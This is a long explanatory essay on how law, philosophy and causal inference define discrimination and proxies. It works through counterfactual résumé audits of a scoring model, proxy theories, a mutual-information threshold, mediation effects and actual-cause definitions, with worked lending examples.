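In 2011, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause to study. A researcher can vary what an employer believes about an applicant's race while holding fixed anything that happened before the employer formed that belief, including the applicant's schooling. Kohler-Hausmann quotes their concession that much depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Doing so should not trouble most lawyers in a disparate treatment case, where an employer is responsible for its own decision and not for the history of segregation.

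Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that people do not perceive race separately from everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an observer watches a woman move her lips and wave a stick. If she wears a pointed hat, the observer sees a witch casting a spell, but without the hat the observer sees a woman talking to herself. They also cite experiments in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record. A researcher who statistically removes the influence of those beliefs may be removing part of what it is to perceive someone as Black. The researcher may have a good reason to do so, but that reason will be a view about which applicants deserve equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state that view openly.

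American law already covers some of this. In *Manhart*, the pension case, the employer lost even though its generalization about women was accurate. An employer who marks down a Black applicant's diploma because of an assumption about Black schools is likewise relying on race, so an auditor should count the effect of that assumption as part of the effect of race.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can change, such as a name, a neighborhood or a dialect. On this view, an experiment measures the effect of one element, not of race as a whole. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the other elements would keep their meaning when one of them changes. Mossé and colleagues think this matters less in a small experiment, since a few hundred fictitious résumés will not change what the name Jamal suggests to employers.

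The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defended another reply in 2022, that audit studies vary signals of race but not race itself. If a name is only a signal, an experimenter can change it without changing race. But then a study that finds no effect of names leaves open whether employers respond to other signals. Mossé and colleagues also point out that, even if names are not part of race, the name Jamal has different associations when a white person has it than when a Black person does. Weinberger answers that the other lines of a résumé will often carry no racial meaning in a narrow experiment. Mossé and colleagues consider this too optimistic.

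Their own solution treats race as a general description of more specific facts, just as "red" is a general description of crimson and scarlet. Changing a name can then be a way of changing race, and the two never appear as separate variables in the same graph. This answers the objection that race cannot be a cause in a causal model. However, the solution works neatly only if the different ways of changing race affect the decision similarly. There are many such ways. For example, changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, would also change the applicant's most likely race. They accept that someone still has to decide which groups of people deserve similar treatment, and they do not claim to have settled that question.

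### One résumé edited three ways

When the decision-maker is a model, the practical obstacle disappears. An auditor can change a name, a pronoun or a stated race, leave the rest of the text alone, and rerun the decision as often as necessary, as researchers have done with many language models. Human testers are never so well matched, and the economist James Heckman has long complained that they may differ in ways that employers notice and researchers miss. The reply that an experiment need only change the signals of race or sex also suits a model that reads only text, since its input contains only signals. But the choice of signal matters, because a name may suggest an applicant's social class as well as her race, while a line stating that she is Black conveys her race directly.

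The auditor still has to choose what to change. Suppose the accountant's résumé gives her name, her women's college and an 18-month career gap after she had a child. The cutoff is 60, and the auditor tries three edits.

| Version of the résumé | Score | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | No |
| Man's name | 58 | No |
| Man's name, coeducational college | 63 | Yes |
| Man's name, coeducational college, no career gap | 69 | Yes |

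Her sex was not a but-for cause on the test that changes only the name. That test looks the purest, but the college still suggests that the applicant is a woman, so the model may have kept treating "him" as one. Men with degrees from women's colleges are also very rare, so the 58 may partly reflect the model's response to a strange combination. Mossé and colleagues warn that an edited résumé can describe a group of people that has no members.

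Changing the college as well removes that signal and gets the applicant an interview. The employer will object that this also changes her education. If the new college has a better accounting program, some of the extra five points have nothing to do with sex. The auditor can look for a college of equal standing, but must decide whether that means equal selectivity, equal teaching or equal success in placing accountants.

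Removing the accountant's career gap compares her with the man she might have been, assuming that a father would probably have kept working. The employer can reply that it did not decide how couples divide childcare, and that 18 months of experience matter to the job. The employer's argument is probably the better one for disparate treatment, and a complaint that career gaps hold women back fits more naturally under disparate impact.

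Even so, the gap may conceal disparate treatment. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), which the US Supreme Court relied on in *Bostock*, a company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. To detect similar treatment by the model, the auditor has to check whether the same gap lowers a woman's score more than a man's. Removing the gap from the man's version added six points. If removing it from the accountant's original résumé adds ten, the model penalizes a woman more for the same gap.

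In a lawsuit, the accountant's expert would presumably change the college as well as the name, while the employer's expert would change only the name. Both could say they had changed her sex and held the rest fixed. An auditor who chooses the edits and records the reasons for them before running the model at least avoids picking the version whose result favors the client.

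## When a neutral trait counts as a proxy

The accountant's expert wants to change her college along with her name, and whether that is fair depends partly on whether the college is a proxy for her sex. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all use the term "proxy", but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, calls its definition "far from obvious". In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) asks when a trait P that looks neutral, such as the applicant's college, is a proxy for a suspect trait S, such as sex, whose use the law restricts. The decision-maker relies on P instead of S to select people with a target trait T, such as being good at accounting.

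An American employer can justify a disparate impact much more easily than disparate treatment. If a neutral trait counts as a proxy for a protected one, the employer may have to meet the harder test for disparate treatment.

### Statistics, history and intention

The simplest statistical account counts any trait that correlates with a protected characteristic as a proxy for it, but almost everything about a person correlates at least slightly with race or sex. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give a narrower definition. A practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. For a predictive model, this means that a neutral trait helps to predict the outcome because it correlates with the protected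 characteristic.

Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Suppose that 30% of people with a variant make a claim, compared with 4% of people without one, whether or not they belong to the group. If 80% of members and 1% of everyone else have a variant, about 25% of members will claim, compared with about 4% of other people. But if the insurer compares only people who have a variant, members and non-members claim equally often, and the same is true of people without one. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information.

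Prince and Schwarcz do not think membership is also a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black. Controlling for race would probably leave membership just as predictive. A trait can therefore be a proxy for one protected attribute and merely correlate with another.

Hellman, a law professor, thinks this account fails in a case she calls unintentional redlining, after the practice of refusing to serve Black neighborhoods. A bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it disproportionately turns down Black and Latino borrowers. Postcodes are also correlated with wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race. Hellman concludes that the postcode would therefore not be a proxy for race under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. However, she describes them as requiring that P's predictive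 power come *only* from its correlation with S, while they wrote "at least in part". On their wording, the postcode could still be a proxy if race accounts for some of its predictive power and the bank has no more direct measure of whatever race is predicting.

Johnson (2024) argues for the historical account in *The Hard Proxy Problem*: an algorithm uses a proxy when discrimination against a protected group explains why it selects the individuals it does. The bank's algorithm uses a proxy for race because segregation explains why a postcode excludes so many Black borrowers. Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticized, a similar account that also required P to correlate with S today. Johnson drops that requirement. Suppose a lender still avoids districts that a bank marked as risky in the 1930s because Black families lived there. On Johnson's account, the boundaries would still be a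 proxy for race even if the residents are now mostly white. That seems to describe correctly where the boundaries came from, but it is less clear that a white applicant who lives there today has suffered race discrimination.

On the intentional account, P is a proxy for S only if someone chose P to select or exclude people with S. Hellman finds this view in *Feeney*, where the Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans survived because the legislature had adopted it "in spite of" its effect on women, not "because of" it. Traditional redlining meets this standard because lenders chose neighborhoods by race, but an algorithm that finds a correlation on its own almost never does.

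Hellman points out that all these accounts require something to explain the connection between P and the people it selects. They differ on whether the explanation should be S's predictive power, a history of injustice or somebody's purpose.

### Capacity and use

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a trait's capacity to act as a proxy from its use as one. A neutral trait has the capacity if someone could infer a protected trait from it. A model uses the neutral trait if that trait affects the model's output. For example, Weerts and colleagues note that software can usually predict skin color from a photograph of a face, but this does not mean that every facial recognition system uses that information to anyone's disadvantage.

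Capacity is easy to find, and it depends on which population the auditor examines. Tschantz imagines a trait that correlates with S in the United States as a whole and strongly in Atlanta, but not in Georgia. If most employers who use a hiring model are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population the auditor should study. Traits can also gain capacity in combination. The language that a family speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are immigrants if the auditor also knows which country they live in. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label a great many features as proxies.

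Requiring that a model use the correlated trait rules out some traits that aren't proxies, but not all of them. A test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia would rely heavily on the test because the allele causes the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation. He reads Prince and Schwarcz as excluding such cases by requiring that the model use the trait because it can reveal the protected trait.

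An auditor can look for this by training the model twice, once with S among the inputs and once without. If the model relies on P less when it has S, then P was probably standing in for S. But this test can mislead when P and S predict T equally well. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, a common statistical method that discourages large weights. It might give P a weight of 1 when P is the only input, and give P and S weights of 0.5 each when it has both. The auditor would conclude that P is a proxy for S, but someone who started with S and added P would see the same change in weights and conclude that S is a proxy for P. The test also measures how the training method responds to S, whereas the accountant needs to know how the finished model used her résumé.

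### Five cases compared

*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) is a useful test of these accounts because years of service (P) and age (S) nearly always rise together. The company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have completed ten years' service and qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that an employer does not discriminate by age merely by acting on years of service. It called the two "analytically distinct", since a worker under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company and an older worker may have only just joined. (Firing someone to stop them from qualifying for a pension breaks a separate federal law.) The Court left open whether workers could bring an age claim against an employer who targets people with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older.

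| Trait P and attribute S | Statistical account | Historical account | Intentional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group and genetic risk | Proxy | Probably not | Not a proxy |
| Postcode and race, unintentional redlining | Perhaps in part | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Veterans' preference and sex | Not a proxy | Probably a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Women's college and sex, in a model's score | Depends on why the college predicts T | Probably a proxy | Not a proxy |
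| Pension status and age | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Only if the employer was targeting older workers |

In all five cases, P has some capacity to reveal S and the decision-maker uses P, so capacity and use are not enough to distinguish the cases. The historical account fits the Facebook group poorly because, as Hellman says, people with a genetic disease might seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. It fits the veterans' preference better. In 1979, 97.7% of veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had excluded women from most positions. The statistical account leads to the opposite conclusion, since Massachusetts wanted to reward military service and the preference would have served that purpose equally well if half of veterans had been women.

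The women's college is the hardest to classify. If past managers gave women low ratings and the model learned to predict those ratings, the college may predict a low rating because its graduates are women. The college is then a proxy on the statistical account. It is not a proxy on that account if the model scored it lower because few of its graduates had studied accounting. The historical account seems to count the college as a proxy either way, at least if women's colleges exist because other colleges used to turn women away. But on that account, an employer would be in the wrong even if it had a good reason to prefer accounting graduates.

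### Close proxies in American courts

*Feeney* remains the constitutional rule, and the federal government has recently applied a similar idea to programs that favor minorities. In a July 2025 memorandum quoted by Hellman, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria acting as proxies are unlawful if the recipient intends them to advantage or disadvantage people by protected traits. Lawyers disagree about whether intention alone is enough. For example, a university might prefer applicants whose parents did not go to college because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. Courts have not settled whether that motive makes the preference a proxy for race.

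Some courts have suggested that a very close proxy counts as the attribute itself. In *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), group home operators told a federal appeals court that a city ordinance restricting the homes targeted people recovering from addiction, whom disability law protects. The court called proxy discrimination a form of open discrimination, in which a policy uses criteria "so closely associated with the disfavored group" that the difference hardly matters. Its example was an employer who discriminates against people with gray hair. But the court made this remark in a footnote, and the operators' case rested mainly on evidence of the city's motives. Hellman cites an earlier appeals court decision, *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), which gave the example of refusing to hire people in wheelchairs.

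Neither court said how close the match must be, or in which direction. Some 30-year-olds have gray hair, and many 60-year-olds do not. The direction mattered a great deal in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), a challenge to California's disability insurance scheme, which did not cover normal pregnancy. The exclusion disadvantaged only women, but the Supreme Court observed that the people who were not pregnant included both women and men, and held that the scheme did not discriminate by sex under the Constitution. Congress reversed the result for employment in 1978 by adding pregnancy to Title VII's definition of sex.

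### Inseparable criteria in the UK and the EU

In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion, treating a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. Weerts and colleagues, who analyze these cases, call such a criterion "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute.

British judges look for an "exact correspondence" between the attribute and the people a criterion disadvantages. Everyone disadvantaged must have the attribute, but not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged. In *James v Eastleigh*, it made no difference that men of 65 and over could swim free, because only men were disadvantaged.

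The UK Supreme Court found no such correspondence in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018). A bakery in Northern Ireland had refused to make a gay customer a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage". The bakers would have refused the same order from anyone, and people of every sexual orientation support gay marriage, so the slogan was not a proxy for the customer's orientation. The Court thought it easier to argue that the slogan was inseparable from his political opinion, which Northern Irish law also protects, but held that the law could not compel the bakers to express a message they disagreed with.

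EU judges have been somewhat more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require people to wear something large, such as a headscarf. Weerts and colleagues note that people might also wear large signs for political reasons, so the match between large signs and religion was not exact.

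The Court of Justice has also been willing to find direct discrimination where the neutral trait matches the protected one quite poorly. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company installed its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about head height elsewhere. The company said this was to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. The Court allowed her to rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbors. It said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents, even though not everyone in the district was Roma.

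Weerts and colleagues apply the cases on inseparable criteria to algorithms by adapting Tschantz's two elements, capacity and use. To establish capacity, a claimant has to show an inextricable link between the criterion (P) and the protected attribute (S). They argue that courts have in practice required a deterministic relationship, in which the claimant would not have met the criterion but for the protected attribute. A correlation, however strong, would not be enough. To establish use, the claimant has to prove that P significantly influenced a worse outcome for her, though it need not be the only or even the main influence.

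A reason for a decision is different from a background condition. Suppose a women-only gym dismisses a female employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She would not have had access to the room if she were a man, so her sex is a background condition, but the gym's reason for dismissing her is the theft.

The accountant's college probably satisfies this test for capacity. Almost everyone with a degree from a women's college is a woman, and she would not have studied there if she were a man. A British court might have to decide whether the correspondence is still exact when the occasional graduate is a man. Her postcode would fail as a proxy for race, since people of other races live there too. She would then have to argue indirect discrimination, or find evidence that her race was the reason for the score, as in *CHEZ*.

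Several apparently neutral inputs can also combine into a criterion that is inseparable from a protected trait. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys and later began to admit girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age is a strong indicator of a person's sex. But if every former pupil above that age attended before the change, a model that rewards the combination rewards only men. It is not yet clear how complicated a combination the courts will accept. Weerts and colleagues also warn developers against treating their test as a certificate, since a model that passes it could still directly discriminate on another basis.

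### Hellman's argument that "proxy" is a verdict

Hellman doubts that better examples will show which definition is correct. People use the word "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional connections, and she sees no way to choose between these uses as descriptions. She thinks people considering a case like the Facebook group want to know whether the law should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on S. Calling P a proxy in that sense is a judgment that the decision-maker has to meet the demanding standard of justification that applies to S, not that the decision is wrong or illegal.

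She compares discrimination with voting. If a club member who cannot attend a meeting signs a form appointing Paul to vote for her, Paul is her proxy. Suppose instead that the rules let the club's president choose who casts an absent member's vote, and the member has no say in how that person votes. The rules may call this person a proxy, but if the point of voting is to let members make their own choices, the club should not count the vote as hers. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of voting, so a correlation between the two people's opinions cannot settle the question.

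Hellman thinks that which account of a proxy is right for discrimination law depends on two disputed questions. The first is whether treating someone worse "because of" S refers to the decision-maker's reasons or to the causes of the decision. She imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor but unconsciously underrates a Black applicant's qualifications. Race caused Jack's decision but was not one of his reasons. If only reasons count, then only the intentional account is possible, and algorithms will hardly ever use proxies. If causes count, all three accounts remain possible, provided that a causal path connects S to the decision through P. Computer scientists have made that condition exact with causal graphs. The second question is why the law protects S.

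Hellman herself thinks that causes count, and that the law protects race and sex because decisions based on them tend to demean people. She therefore asks whether excluding people by a neutral trait expresses much the same thing as excluding them by a protected one. Wellesley is widely known as a women's college, so a model that marks down its graduates is using a proxy for sex. Postcodes in lending are a closer case, but she finds it plausible that they are a proxy for race because the history of redlining is well known. On her view, a preference for students whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it for racial reasons.

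Johnson wants a descriptive theory, and could reply that we need to know what a proxy is before deciding what to do about it. But Hellman observes that Johnson tests her theory by whether examples feel "morally dubious", which suggests that Johnson is already judging what the law should do. Hellman's approach also has a practical advantage. Some philosophers regard facts such as where people live as part of what race is, not as proxies for it. A court doesn't have to settle that dispute if it would treat the trait as S either way.

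Hellman's own test is harder to apply to a model that combines hundreds of inputs into something equivalent to "woman". The public does not know that the combination exists, so using it may not express anything. According to Tschantz, the legal scholars Alexander and Cole hesitated to condemn covert proxy discrimination partly because it does too little to reinforce negative attitudes. Yet the accountant's complaint seems strongest in this kind of case. Johnson's theory handles it better, because she argues that apparent proxy discrimination is ordinary discrimination if the algorithm explicitly represents the protected trait. Hellman could agree that the model is acting on S itself, but then someone has to decide which internal representations count as S.

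### A mutual-information threshold

To avoid most of these arguments, Swisher proposes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that lawmakers presume discrimination whenever a model's output reveals too much about a protected attribute, regardless of the model's inputs or anyone's intent. A plaintiff would no longer have to identify which feature caused the disparity.

He measures the connection using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. If X is race and Y is the model's recommendation, the formula is

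I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where the sum covers every combination of race and recommendation. If the two are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y) in every combination and the result is zero. Swisher's example is a model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. White applicants whom the model recommends make up 40% of the total, as do Black applicants whom it does not. The other two combinations make up 10% each. If race and recommendation were independent, each combination would make up 25%. The larger combinations contribute about 0.271 each and the smaller ones subtract about 0.132 each, which gives 0.278 bits. The maximum here is 1 bit, when the recommendation reveals race perfectly.

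Swisher suggests a ceiling of 0.1 bits, or 10% of the maximum, for illustration. He concedes that any number would be "somewhat arbitrary", but says the same of the four-fifths rule. But the two standards give very different results, as further examples with equal groups show.

| Recommended out of 500 in each group | Lower selection rate divided by higher | Mutual information in bits | Above 0.1? |
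|---|---|---|---|
| 400 white, 100 Black | 0.25 | 0.278 | Yes |
| 340 white, 160 Black | 0.47 | 0.096 | No |
| 50 white, 0 Black | 0 | 0.052 | No |
| 250 men, 245 women | 0.98 | 0.0001 | No |

A model could recommend white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants and stay under the ceiling. It could even reject every Black applicant if it also rejected most white applicants. When a model recommends very few people, its output carries little information, and an auditor can infer almost nothing about an applicant's race from a rejection. Dividing by the entropy of the protected attribute, as Swisher suggests, would not help, because that entropy is 1 bit for two equal groups and the figures stay the same.

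In the last row, the model rejects all ten women from women's colleges and recommends half of the other applicants. Under the British test, this could well be direct discrimination. Yet the mutual information is close to zero, because ten applicants barely affect the total. Weerts and colleagues found a similar problem in census data from 1994. The score for sex and "relationship to the householder" was only 0.271 in their unit, or about 0.39 bits, although 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. The categories for people who were neither husbands nor wives had lowered the score.

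The threshold would also catch models that do not use a proxy in any ordinary sense. Suppose a moving company's model recommends applicants only if they can lift a heavy box, and that 400 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women can. The result is again 0.278 bits. But strength matters to the job among both men and women, so its usefulness does not come from revealing anyone's sex. Swisher would let the company defend its model, but the company would have to show a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists, which is a stricter standard than business necessity. Lowering the threshold to catch the model that rejects every Black applicant would hold more employers like this one to that standard.

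A trait may not count as a proxy even if it perfectly matches a protected group in the data. In the census data, all 23 people from Laos were in the Asian and Pacific Islander category. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link between the two, because 23 people is a small sample and because the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. They would want a plausible causal explanation alongside any statistic.

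According to Swisher, Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* favors comparing a decision tool with the available alternatives and choosing the one with the least "proxy power", with a legal limit on how much is allowed. This comparison would help the moving company if every adequate lifting test had much the same effect.

Swisher does not present mutual information as a universal measure of fairness, and lawmakers could reasonably use it to decide which models deserve a closer look. If they adopted it as the definition of proxy discrimination, they would be deciding that the law should treat any output closely tied to sex as if it were sex. The moving company could fairly ask why that rule should apply to lifting boxes, and lawmakers could not answer by citing the 0.278 bits of mutual information.

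## Splitting a disparity into causal pathways

Mutual information measures how closely a decision tracks race or sex, but it does not identify how the connection arose. One lender may approve fewer Black applicants because it looks at income, and another because it deducts points for race, yet the mutual information between race and approval could be the same for both. Mediation analysis divides the effect of a protected attribute among the pathways that lead from it to the decision.

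Suppose a lender scores applicants from two groups. A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, income is in thousands of dollars, and postcode risk is a rating of the applicant's neighborhood.

income = 50 − 10A

postcode risk = 2 + 3A

score = 0.8 × income − 2 × postcode risk − A

An applicant from group 0 scores 40 − 4 − 0 = 36, and an applicant from group 1 scores 32 − 10 − 1 = 21. Of the 15 points between them, 8 run through income and 6 through postcode. The lender takes off the last point for belonging to group 1. It approves anyone who scores at least 31. (The equations assume that someone's group can change while other things stay fixed, which Kohler-Hausmann and Hu would dispute for race.)

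### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(a) be the score that an applicant would get if she belonged to group a, and M(a) the income and postcode risk that she would then have. E means the average over all applicants. The total effect is

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 21 − 36 = −15

This is how much the average score changes if everyone moves from group 0 to group 1, and their incomes and postcodes change accordingly.

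The controlled direct effect is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] = −1

Here the auditor sets everyone's income and postcode risk to some chosen values m and changes only the group.

The natural direct effect is

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] = 35 − 36 = −1

The group changes, but each applicant keeps the income and postcode that she would have had in group 0.

The natural indirect effect does the opposite:

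NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] = 22 − 36 = −14

Each applicant stays in group 0 but gets the income and postcode that she would have had in group 1.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the difference between "controlled" and "natural" direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The patient in his example takes aspirin only when she is on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on her, because without the drug she would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor makes her take aspirin either way.

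The natural indirect effect combines income and postcode, although a lender may have a good reason to consider one and not the other. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) criticizes it for mixing explainable effects with unfair ones. A path-specific effect separates them by giving the group its new value along one path and its old value along all the others. For income, this is

PSE(income) = E[Y(0, income(1), risk(0))] − E[Y(0)] = 28 − 36 = −8

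The applicant has the income of group 1 and is otherwise a member of group 0. The same calculation for postcode gives 30 − 36 = −6.

### Pearl's reading of *Carson*

Pearl connects the natural direct effect with a sentence from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996). Cathy Carson, who was white, lost her job at the steel company during her probationary period, and another white employee replaced her. She claimed race discrimination, and the trial court thought that her replacement's race defeated the claim. The federal appeals court disagreed. In the opinion, which appears in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the judges wrote that the central question in any such case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". (Carson still lost, because she had too little evidence against the company's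 explanation that she was a mediocre worker who got on badly with her colleagues.)

Pearl calls his condition for a natural direct effect a literal translation of this test. Under this condition, the employee's race changes but her qualifications stay as they were, even if her race affected them. Nabi and Shpitser (2017) interpret the test the same way in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*.

The test changes the refused loan applicant's group to 0 but leaves her income at 40 and her postcode risk at 5. She scores 22 instead of 21, and the lender still refuses her, so on Pearl's reading she has not suffered discrimination.

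But the judges did not say what "everything else" includes. They were explaining why the replacement's race did not decide the case, and the outcome did not depend on whether Carson's race had affected her qualifications. If "everything else" means only things that do not depend on race, the test measures the total effect, and the applicant would have scored 36. Pearl's reading suits a qualification that an employer may legitimately consider, but under it a lender that chose its postcodes to keep one race out would also pass the test.

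### From scores to decisions

The three effects on the score add up because the score is a weighted sum, but effects on a decision with a cutoff need not add up. The table starts with an applicant from group 0 and adds one or more of group 1's disadvantages.

| Disadvantages of group 1 | Score | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | Yes |
| Deduction for group | 35 | Yes |
| Postcode | 30 | No |
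| Postcode and deduction | 29 | No |
| Income | 28 | No |
| Income and deduction | 27 | No |
| Income and postcode | 22 | No |
| All three | 21 | No |

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the total effect on the decision is −1. The effect through income is −1 and the effect through postcode is also −1, so the parts add up to −2. If the auditor instead starts from the bottom of the table and removes either disadvantage alone, the decision doesn't change, so the parts add up to 0.

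Even the natural direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. If the lender lowers its approval line to 22, a member of group 0 would still get a loan with only the deduction, or with only group 1's income and postcode, so both natural effects are zero. But someone with all three disadvantages scores 21 and is refused, so the total effect is still −1. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0. The two effects in this equation start from different groups.

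*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) objects that the natural indirect effect depends on which group the analyst takes as the reference. The direct effect also depends on this choice. With the approval line at 22, the one-point deduction doesn't change the decision for an applicant with the income and postcode of group 0, but the real applicant loses her loan because of it. An auditor investigating a complaint should therefore start from the complainant's own income and postcode.

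### Two sufficient causes of one refusal

With the approval line back at 31, the applicant's group is a but-for cause of her refusal, because she would have scored 36 in group 0. Neither her income nor her postcode is a but-for cause, because raising her income to 50 would give her only 29, and lowering her postcode's risk to 2 would give her only 27. But either disadvantage alone was enough to get an applicant from group 0 refused, so her refusal is overdetermined, like the rejection of the warehouse applicant who was both too old and unlicensed.

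The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by counting a factor as a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some suitable contingency, meaning a change to some other fact. If the applicant's postcode risk had been 2, she would have got the loan with an income of 50 (a score of 35) but not with an income of 40 (a score of 27), so her income is a cause. Her postcode is also a cause, because the outcome would have depended on it if her income had been 50.

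They also define a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the factor decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The loan applicant's income and postcode each have responsibility 1/2, because one change is enough to make either decisive. Her group has responsibility 1. The one-point deduction has responsibility 0, because adding or removing it never moves anyone in the table across the line.

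A court should not use these numbers to divide damages, because they are not shares of the blame. Income took more points off her score than postcode did, but the two have the same responsibility, and the 11 voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2 rather than 1.

Contingencies could make nearly anything a cause, so Chockler and Halpern add a restriction. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw would have been decisive if Suzy hadn't thrown, but his rock never hit the bottle. Once the causal model includes a variable for whose rock hit, the definition counts only Suzy's throw as a cause. Similarly, if a lender's system refused anyone with an income under 45 before looking up the postcode, the postcode would not be a cause of the refusal, however bad it was. As in the warehouse case, the auditor has to know the order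 of the steps.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter version, in which the analyst may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, neither income nor postcode is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, because changing both gives 35, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the stricter definition to a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist alone would have started, and again gives each a responsibility of 1/2. Halpern admits he cannot prove that any one definition is right.

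Both versions let the analyst try any alternative value of a factor. With an income of 60, the applicant would have scored 37, which would make her income a but-for cause. The results above hold only if the alternatives are limited to the other group's income and postcode. That restriction makes sense in a discrimination case, where the question is how she would have fared in the other group.

### Resolving variables and proxies

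None of these definitions specifies which pathways are objectionable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask the analyst to decide this openly by labeling variables in the causal graph. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the skeptic's viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect unless the path contains a resolving variable.

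They call the other viewpoint benevolent, because it allows every path except those that pass through a proxy. A proxy here is an observable variable that depends on the attribute and that we think should not affect the decision. A model R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The term "do" marks an intervention, so the condition requires the model's outputs to have the same distribution whatever value the analyst gives the proxy.

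Suppose a regulator decides that income is a resolving variable and postcode is a proxy. The 8 points through income are then acceptable, and the other 7 are unresolved discrimination. The score also shows proxy discrimination, because raising the postcode risk from 2 to 5 lowers the score by 6 points. If the lender stopped using postcodes but kept the deduction, the proxy discrimination would disappear, but the lender would still be marking people down for their group. An auditor who tested only for proxies would miss that deduction, which is the most blatant part of the formula.

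Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no statistical criterion can reliably detect unresolved discrimination, even if it uses the full joint distribution of attributes, features, outcomes and predictions. They construct two causal graphs that produce exactly the same data, one with unresolved discrimination and one without. The four-fifths rule and the mutual-information threshold are both statistical criteria in this sense.

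In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a regulator who uses similar labels to certify a bank's loan system. The bank must make a business case for each input it asks the regulator to allow, such as salary. The system is fair if, for every individual applicant and not just on average, changing protected attributes while holding the allowed inputs fixed never changes the decision.

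In the example, an overdetermined refusal can pass such a test. If the regulator allows income, the applicant keeps her income of 40, loses the other two disadvantages and scores 28. If the regulator allows only postcode, she keeps her postcode and scores 30. Both scores still lead to refusal, so her complaint fails whichever input the lender persuades the regulator to allow. The system as a whole still fails the test, because an applicant from group 0 who kept her income of 50 but moved to group 1 would see her score fall from 36 to 29 and lose her loan. The regulator should therefore test approved applicants as well as those who complain.

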